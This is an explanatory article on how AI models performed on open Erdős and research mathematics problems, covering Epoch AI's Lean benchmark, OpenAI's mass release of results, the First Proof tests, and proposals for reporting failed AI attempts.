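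A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Volunteers had already written 50 of the statements in Lean for the Formal Conjectures collection. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A program called Comparator checks that a submitted proof is valid, proves exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions.

The models have no internet access, but they can run code, use a computer algebra system and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without human help. The attempt ends when the model solves the problem, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

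Requiring a Lean proof makes it certain that a reported success is correct, but a model that finds a correct argument can still fail if it runs out of money while formalising it. The unit distance proof, which has 1.2 million lines of Lean, would very probably have scored nothing under these rules.

### Two conjectures for Astra, none for the others

Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1). Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. By contrast, Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

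One of the two solutions was to #126, which concerns the primes that divide at least one of the sums of pairs from a set of n different whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the sums 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which give the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least in proportion to log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least in proportion to √n, which is much faster than log n. When n is a million, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 14.

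The other was to #74, which concerns infinite graphs that are almost bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be colored with two colors so that joined points always differ. In #74, removing at most f(n) lines is enough to make any n points of the graph bipartite, where f(n) grows without limit but very slowly. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly f grew. Astra disproved this by showing that three colors always suffice if f grows slowly enough.

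Astra also disproved a third conjecture, #1, in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that seemed to have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and excluded the solution to #1, which had cost $405. Counting it would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

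Two successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 68 is about 0.8% to 10%, and a model that solved none could still have a true rate of up to 5%. The scores alone therefore do not establish that Astra is better than the other four, but repeated attempts provide much stronger evidence that it is.

### What happened when Astra tried again

Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, often with larger budgets and different software around the model. These attempts did not follow the benchmark's rules and do not affect its score. Including the first run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

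| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

After the benchmark run, Astra solved #74 in all five further attempts and #126 in all three, each time for less than $300. Its original successes were therefore not luck. The four other models had each failed on both problems, so the difference between them and Astra is almost certainly real.

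By contrast, someone who tried Astra once on problem #548 would probably have recorded a failure. Problem #571 has the same record, and both successes cost more than the benchmark allows.

A low budget can also make a reliable success look like luck. The six solutions to #74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. If Epoch AI had stopped every attempt at $100, Astra would have solved the problem in only two of six attempts, the same rate as for #548.

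On a first look, Epoch AI found three distinct arguments among Astra's six solutions to #74 and three among Astra's four solutions to #126, although the two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same.

Astra failed on most of the other problems. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. It may still be able to solve some of them, because a model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. But ten of its 14 successful attempts were on two problems, which fits the earlier mixture of easy and hard problems far better than a list on which every problem has the same small chance of being solved.

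The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Epoch AI puts the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Since Astra had already disproved #1 in that run, the other $200,000 or so added only #548 and #571. Part of the money was spent solving the same problems again, which helps measure reliability but doesn't increase the number of problems solved.

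### Hard problems with short answers

Problem #1 was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small N can be if a set of n whole numbers, none larger than N, has no two different subsets with the same sum. The powers of two give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 8 for four numbers, but the set {3, 5, 6, 7} lowers this to 7. Erdős believed that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes, if n is large enough.

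The proof of #548 is surprisingly short for a well-known conjecture from 1962. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k points, where n is at least k and a tree is a connected graph without loops. For k = 3, the only tree is two lines that share a point. The conjecture is true in this case because n points have room for at most n/2 separate lines, so a graph with more than n/2 lines must have two that meet.

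Astra's proof adds up the number of lines at the first point in every possible ordering of the graph's n points. If the graph has m lines, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and each line has two ends. Astra then showed, by induction on the tree, that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain the tree. Such a graph therefore has m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more lines must contain the tree. Most of the proof is this induction, which keeps track of the orderings whose opening stretch contains a copy of the tree.

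A problem's reputation is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Specialists had proved many special cases of #548, yet the whole conjecture followed from a short argument they had missed. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the most difficult of Astra's five, but Astra solved #571 as often as #548.

### Seventeen solutions by late October

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter of the total. Epoch AI lists every solution it knows of, whether it came from the benchmark, from other attempts or from outsiders. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 papers.

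The 25% is the share of the list solved in about two months, and it is not comparable with Astra's 3%. Anyone could contribute, using any model, with no limit on attempts or spending, and nobody counted the failures. The 25% is still remarkable, because Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before then.

Published solutions will also make later scores harder to interpret, because future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI proposes dropping any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves fewer and probably harder problems.

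### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The October release is the largest run of 2026 for which the number of problems attempted was published. It covered about 4,000 problems from across mathematics and produced 372 groups of results, a rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of these groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
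|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof at first, and OpenAI said it would add more.

The corrections hardly change these rates, which depend far more on whether special cases are counted. OpenAI withdrew three papers and had repaired 14 others by 10 October. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Even if each withdrawn paper had been the only support for a separate full solution, the rate for full solutions would fall only from 5.9% to 5.8%.

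Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Exceptions include a major result about the Riemann zeta function, for which OpenAI did not use its standard procedure. According to OpenAI, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

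Those three hours do not include the failures. OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems for each result it published and about 17 for each full solution. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the total was about 32 hours per result and 51 hours per full solution, which is still little for solving an open problem.

### Where the 45% came from

Leech and colleagues note that 9.3% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 45% probably comes from a chart comparing an internal OpenAI model with Astra on open mathematics problems. The chart appeared in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), which announced that the internal model had settled a famous question about the equations for the motion of fluids.

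Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the internal model's highest pass rate as nearly 48%, almost three times Astra's best, which was therefore about 16%. Since the 48% is a maximum, the 45% may be another point on the same chart.

OpenAI selected the problems for this test, so the 45% rate does not mean that the model could solve 45% of open problems. Similarly, Alpöge's 50% rate with Claude Fable 5 applied only to problems that Astra had already solved.

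The October results came from the model OpenAI announced in September, though its training may have continued in between. Its success rate was about five times as high on the selected set as on the 4,000 problems. Astra's was also about five times as high on OpenAI's selected set (16%) as on Bloom's list (3%). On the selected set, the newer model's success rate was only three times Astra's. The budgets also differed, but the choice of problems seems to matter at least as much as a new generation of model.

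The Navier–Stokes result shows how much the effort per problem can vary. It took about 10,000 agents, working at once, 88 hours. OpenAI had started on all the open Millennium Prize Problems (six of the original seven, each with a $1 million prize) and moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked most promising. It would make little sense to count that as one attempt and a single prompt to a single agent as another.

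### Why the rates do not form a trend

Someone who plotted the published rates in order would get a strange graph:

| When | System | Problems tried | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | An apparently new result | 0.6% |
| Early 2026 | DeepMind's Lean agent | 353 Erdős statements | A Lean proof | 2.5% |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | A Lean proof for at most $300 | 2.9% |
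| September 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | Selected open problems | A pass in OpenAI's test | Up to 48% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 open problems | A full solution | 5.9% |

The success rates on this graph do not track AI's ability. The rate rose only from 2.5% in February to 2.9% in August, despite a large improvement in AI, because DeepMind's agent worked through whatever volunteers had formalised, while Astra faced problems that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty. AI did not improve enormously when the rate reached 48% in September, or lose most of its ability when the rate fell to 5.9% in October. That fall came with a much broader list of problems and a stricter definition of success.

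Even running every new model on all the open Erdős problems would not give a clean trend, because the easiest problems leave the list as people solve them. In the earlier hypothetical list of 60 easy and 540 hard problems, a model solves 1.3% on its first pass. After ten passes, only about 17 easy problems remain, so the same model would solve less than 0.5% of what is left.

Comparisons on a fixed list avoid this. Astra beat four other models on Bloom's list, and OpenAI's internal model beat Astra on the selected set. Astra also solved five problems that were open when Aletheia went through the site in December. All three comparisons suggest real and rapid improvement, but none gives a current success rate for Erdős problems in general.

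### Is the median Erdős problem within reach?

When Tao gave his estimate in January, he also remarked that the median Erdős problem was not within reach of AI. The test of this is whether a model could solve at least half of the open problems at a reasonable cost. Models clearly could not do so in January. DeepMind's two runs used strong models on long lists of problems, and both had success rates below 3%.

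The number of open problems has fallen only slowly since January. The site had 696 problems not classified as solved that month and 652 in August. Willems's most recent count, for 17 October, is 645. Bloom added about 40 problems during this time, so people and AI together resolved roughly 90. If they had resolved half of January's open problems, fewer than 400 would remain.

These counts probably understate what AI had achieved by October. The number of resolved problems rose by only 11 between August and 17 October, yet by 29 October Epoch AI knew of solutions to 17 conjectures on Bloom's short list alone. The site's labels seem to be updated some time after problems are solved, perhaps because hundreds of papers can appear in one day. Outsiders also could not try the strongest models on the rest of the list, because those models were not public.

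Bloom's list is the best reason to think the median problem may be close. If a quarter of the problems he considered hardest and most interesting were solved within about two months, we would expect an ordinary open problem to be easier still. But companies and mathematicians try famous problems first and spend more on them, and #548 shows that a problem can look much harder than it is. An obscure problem may also be hard, even if nobody has written a paper about it.

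Tao's remark was right in January, and the results up to October do not overturn it. But it would be unwise to rely on it for long, given how quickly AI began solving famous problems. Someone could test it directly and fairly cheaply by drawing 68 of the open problems at random and giving a leading model one attempt at each, with Epoch AI's limit of $300 per problem. The test would cost at most $20,400, and if the model could solve the median problem, it should solve about half of the sample.

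## How can AI attempts be reported so that failures are counted?

A random sample like this would be easy to interpret, because everyone would know beforehand which problems the model had to try and how much it could spend. Most public evidence about AI in mathematics is much harder to interpret. Tao complained about this in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026.

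In the essay based on the lecture, Tao criticised the evidence in a single passage. Epoch AI later divided his criticism into four shortcomings and added the last one below:

- Reporting bias: people announce successes and keep quiet about failures.
- Undisclosed costs: readers don't learn how many attempts or how much computing a result took.
- Unclear human help: a mathematician may have steered the model towards the answer.
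- Overlap with the literature: part of the solution may already be in print, and so in the model's training data.
- No comparison: people rarely test different models on the same problems.

People could report AI attempts better by keeping a public log, by fixing the list of problems in advance, by having AI companies disclose everything they tried, or by publishing prompts and transcripts. Each of these remedies deals with only some of the shortcomings:

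| | Public log | Fixed problem set | Company's disclosure | Prompts and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Reduced | Removed | Removed, if complete | Unchanged |
| Undisclosed costs | Depends on contributors | Removed, if the organisers run the tests | Removed, if failures are included | Reduced |
| Unclear human help | Depends on contributors | Removed, if the organisers run the tests | Reduced | Mostly removed |
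| Overlap with the literature | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced, if the company searches | Reduced |
| No comparison | Mostly unchanged | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Who checks the proofs | Volunteers | Referees or Lean | The company, then other mathematicians | Whoever reads them |

### Logging every attempt

The main weakness of the public attempts database is that contributors can see the result before deciding whether to submit it. A stricter log would ask people to register an attempt before starting it, as drug companies do with their trials. A registered attempt with no result would count as a probable failure. But nobody can force hobbyists to register, and asking a chatbot takes less time than filling in a form. Registration would work better for automated agents, which can make the entry themselves.

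Logging a failure need not take up scarce expert time. If the model returned no solution, or the user spotted the mistake, the entry needs only a line or two and no referee. Experts have to read the other claimed solutions, but they would have to do that without a log too.

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians to test AI on research problems, planned a light version of this for June and July 2026. The organisers would release a few problems for anyone to try, and ask participants for a complete transcript and a record of the computing they used. They decided not to verify the answers, which keeps the cost down but leaves readers to judge the proofs.

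A log also needs somebody to maintain it, and mathematicians have had little professional reason to do so. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the future of mathematical research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories. It also recommends that departments give credit in hiring and promotion for maintaining crowd-sourced projects, and put less weight on who proved a result first.

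None of the summit's ten top recommendations mentions failed attempts. Still, young mathematicians would have more reason to log failures if it helped them get a job. Tao's essay more directly calls for new venues that publish negative or partial results.

### First Proof in February

With a fixed problem set, nobody can quietly drop the failures, because readers know which problems the models were given. In *First Proof*, posted on 5 February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of at most five pages but had not published the answers. For a week, anyone could try the problems with any AI system and any amount of human help, and then they released their solutions.

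The organisers also tested some models themselves. Scientific American reported that the models gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. A proof nearly identical to the ninth turned out to exist already. An archived copy of a team member's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first problem, though the models still failed to fill in the gaps. Even the experts who wrote the questions could not be sure that the answers weren't already on the internet.

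OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten answers were correct. Using the same fixed list of problems for everyone dealt with reporting bias but little else. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI did better because of its model, its budget or help from its mathematicians. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases could not tell how much of the work AI had done alone.

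### First Proof in June

For the next round, the organisers registered a nonprofit foundation and ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. The ten new problems again came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the proofs, which could now be up to eight pages long. Contributors could show a problem to an AI model only through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down in advance how hard they thought the problem was and what was new in their proof.

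The organisers gave four systems 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call publicly available models, from a joint ETH Zurich and Aarhus team, a UCLA team and a Princeton team. Liam Price, who had worked on #728 and #1196, was on the Zurich–Aarhus team. The systems produced 39 solutions, because a technical fault left the Zurich–Aarhus system without an answer to one problem. Thirty expert referees graded the solutions, with two or three on each. They saw randomly assigned animal names instead of the systems' names.

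Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best solutions to two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, a question in geometry.

The seven successes are a combined score for four systems, so one of them would have scored seven only if it passed every problem that any of them passed. Ten problems are also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 is wide, from about 40% to 89%. The score can't be compared with success rates on Erdős problems, since every First Proof problem had a known, fairly short solution. Progress from February to June is also hard to measure because the problems, the rules and the grading all changed.

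### What the failures cost

The organisers published the cost of every attempt, so readers can see what the failures cost. The four systems used about $9,100 of computing, or $1,300 for each of the seven problems that at least one of them solved. They spent about $1,250 on the geometry problem, including $951 by the Zurich–Aarhus system, which spent more on this problem than on any other.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $8 to $16 per problem. The Zurich–Aarhus and UCLA harnesses, built on the same model, cost roughly 30 and 40 times as much. The organisers found that harnesses can improve on the model's mathematics, but a reader who saw only the best proofs would not know what the improvement cost.

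These figures leave out the referees, who wrote at least 78 reports. Many met at Harvard for two days and received modest research funding. Foundations and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, funded the project through unconditional donations. This is a reasonable way to pay for checking, although it makes the project partly dependent on the industry it tests. Tao, who cited First Proof in his essay as an independent assessment, also co-led the UCLA team. Hiding the systems' names from the referees helps protect the grading from such connections.

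Epoch AI points out that First Proof has to repeat all this grading for every new system. Epoch AI's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids human grading by having Lean check the proofs, but it can use only problems that people can state in Lean. Unlike Lean, human referees can judge whether an argument is new and whether it credits earlier work.

### Unpublished answers, published methods

The June round shows that a problem can overlap with published work even if its answer is unpublished. In 2025 the mathematician Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he asked for a proof that √3 is also the limit when the strip consists of triangles that change shape in certain ways.

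Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the AI systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Several of the solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing him. This is good evidence that the systems can find and adapt a relevant proof, which is useful in research, but weak evidence that they could have devised the original idea.

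By contrast, one system solved a problem about random processes that the contributors had spent four to five weeks on. Its approach differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. A bare score of seven out of ten counts the two successes equally.

The grading rules also prevented poor references from lowering the score, because referees had to rate any comprehensible, correct proof "minor revisions" or better. Referees flagged missing or wrong references in 23 of the 39 solutions. One solution to Schwartz's problem passed, although the organisers said a journal would probably have rejected it at once for lack of attribution.

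Publishing the answers also means a problem set can't be reused, so First Proof needs new problems for every round. It planned a third round for August to October. Open problems stay usable for longer because no answer can be memorised until somebody finds one.

### What the advisory group asked for

Volunteers' logs and outside tests don't cover the work that companies do privately with their strongest models, so only the companies know what they tried. In his lecture, Tao urged mathematicians to set the rules for AI in their field rather than let outsiders do it (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Two months later, a group of mathematicians proposed such rules.

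OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* on 21 September 2026 that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they chose to set up an independent group and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The group's nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company.

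AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received over 600 replies. On 29 September, it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It recommended that companies publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Companies should also search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently.

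The recommendation most relevant to failures is for companies that publish many results at once. They should also report how many other problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve, and explain how they chose the problems. Even a company that reported every failure could inflate its success rate by choosing problems that suit its model.

The group asked for the number of failures but not a list of them. The number is enough to calculate a success rate, but a list would let other people try the same problems with different models, which would help with the lack of comparison that Epoch AI criticised. They could also check whether the failures were of comparable difficulty, which the recommendation otherwise leaves the company to judge.

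### What OpenAI disclosed in October

OpenAI's release of 6 October, a week later, met some of these requests:

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The number of comparable problems that failed | Said that the model had tried about 4,000 problems in all |
| Prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Published summaries for the same ten |
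| Time and cost | Estimated the computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formal proofs, as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results at first |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| No testing of advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Used an internal model |

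The most important improvement on OpenAI's August announcement was the number of attempted problems, which that announcement had left out. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) put the 4,000 attempts right under its headline. Disclosing the number of attempted problems takes little effort, and it seems to get the number into news coverage.

The table's last row lists the group's first request. In a statement the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the group's position. AHM (2026) also called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". The accusation is fair with regard to the first request. But the group wrote its other recommendations for companies that keep testing internal models, so OpenAI's partial compliance with them still has some value.

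The disclosure is also hard to verify because OpenAI used an internal model. Outsiders can check the published proofs, but they can't rerun the model on the 4,000 problems to see whether it fails as often as OpenAI says. A week before the recommendations came out, Hairer (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, that companies could simply ignore the group's advice and would try to use it for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to say how companies should publish results could hardly complain about how they did it.

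### Prompts and transcripts

Prompts and transcripts are the best evidence of how much people helped. If a prompt contains only the problem, the model found the method itself, but if it suggests a theorem or a field to look in, its writer deserves some of the credit. OpenAI said most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would mean little human help. Readers can check this for only ten of the results.

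Even for those ten, OpenAI published only summaries of the model's work. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A summary can leave out the dead ends and the papers the model consulted, which a reader would need to judge how hard the problem was or how much the work overlaps with the literature. Google DeepMind was more open about its Aletheia agent. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* directs readers to a public page with the agent's detailed prompts and outputs.

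Full transcripts have the opposite drawback of being too long for anyone to read in full. In First Proof's June round, the four systems generated about 118 million tokens of output and reasoning for 39 solutions. People can still search the transcripts for the title of a paper or the name of a theorem, but they can't see what a model learned in training. And if a company publishes transcripts only for its successes, they don't correct the success rate.

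### What companies need to keep secret

Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. For example, a competitor could use a model's full reasoning to train its own model. But this is a poor reason to withhold the number of failures, which reveals very little about how a model works.

The case for hiding prompts is also fairly weak. OpenAI let First Proof publish the unremarkable prompt it supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In a few sentences, the prompt asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations and told the model to work very hard. OpenAI could have published all the October prompts without losing much if they were similar, and readers have more reason to see them if they were more elaborate.

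First Proof avoided the conflict over secrecy by testing only systems built on public models, so its results don't cover the strongest models that companies keep private. An outside tester can cover those too if a company grants access before release. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra this way and published the model's failures along with its successes. Readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI for the number of failures, and OpenAI didn't have to make the model public to have it tested.
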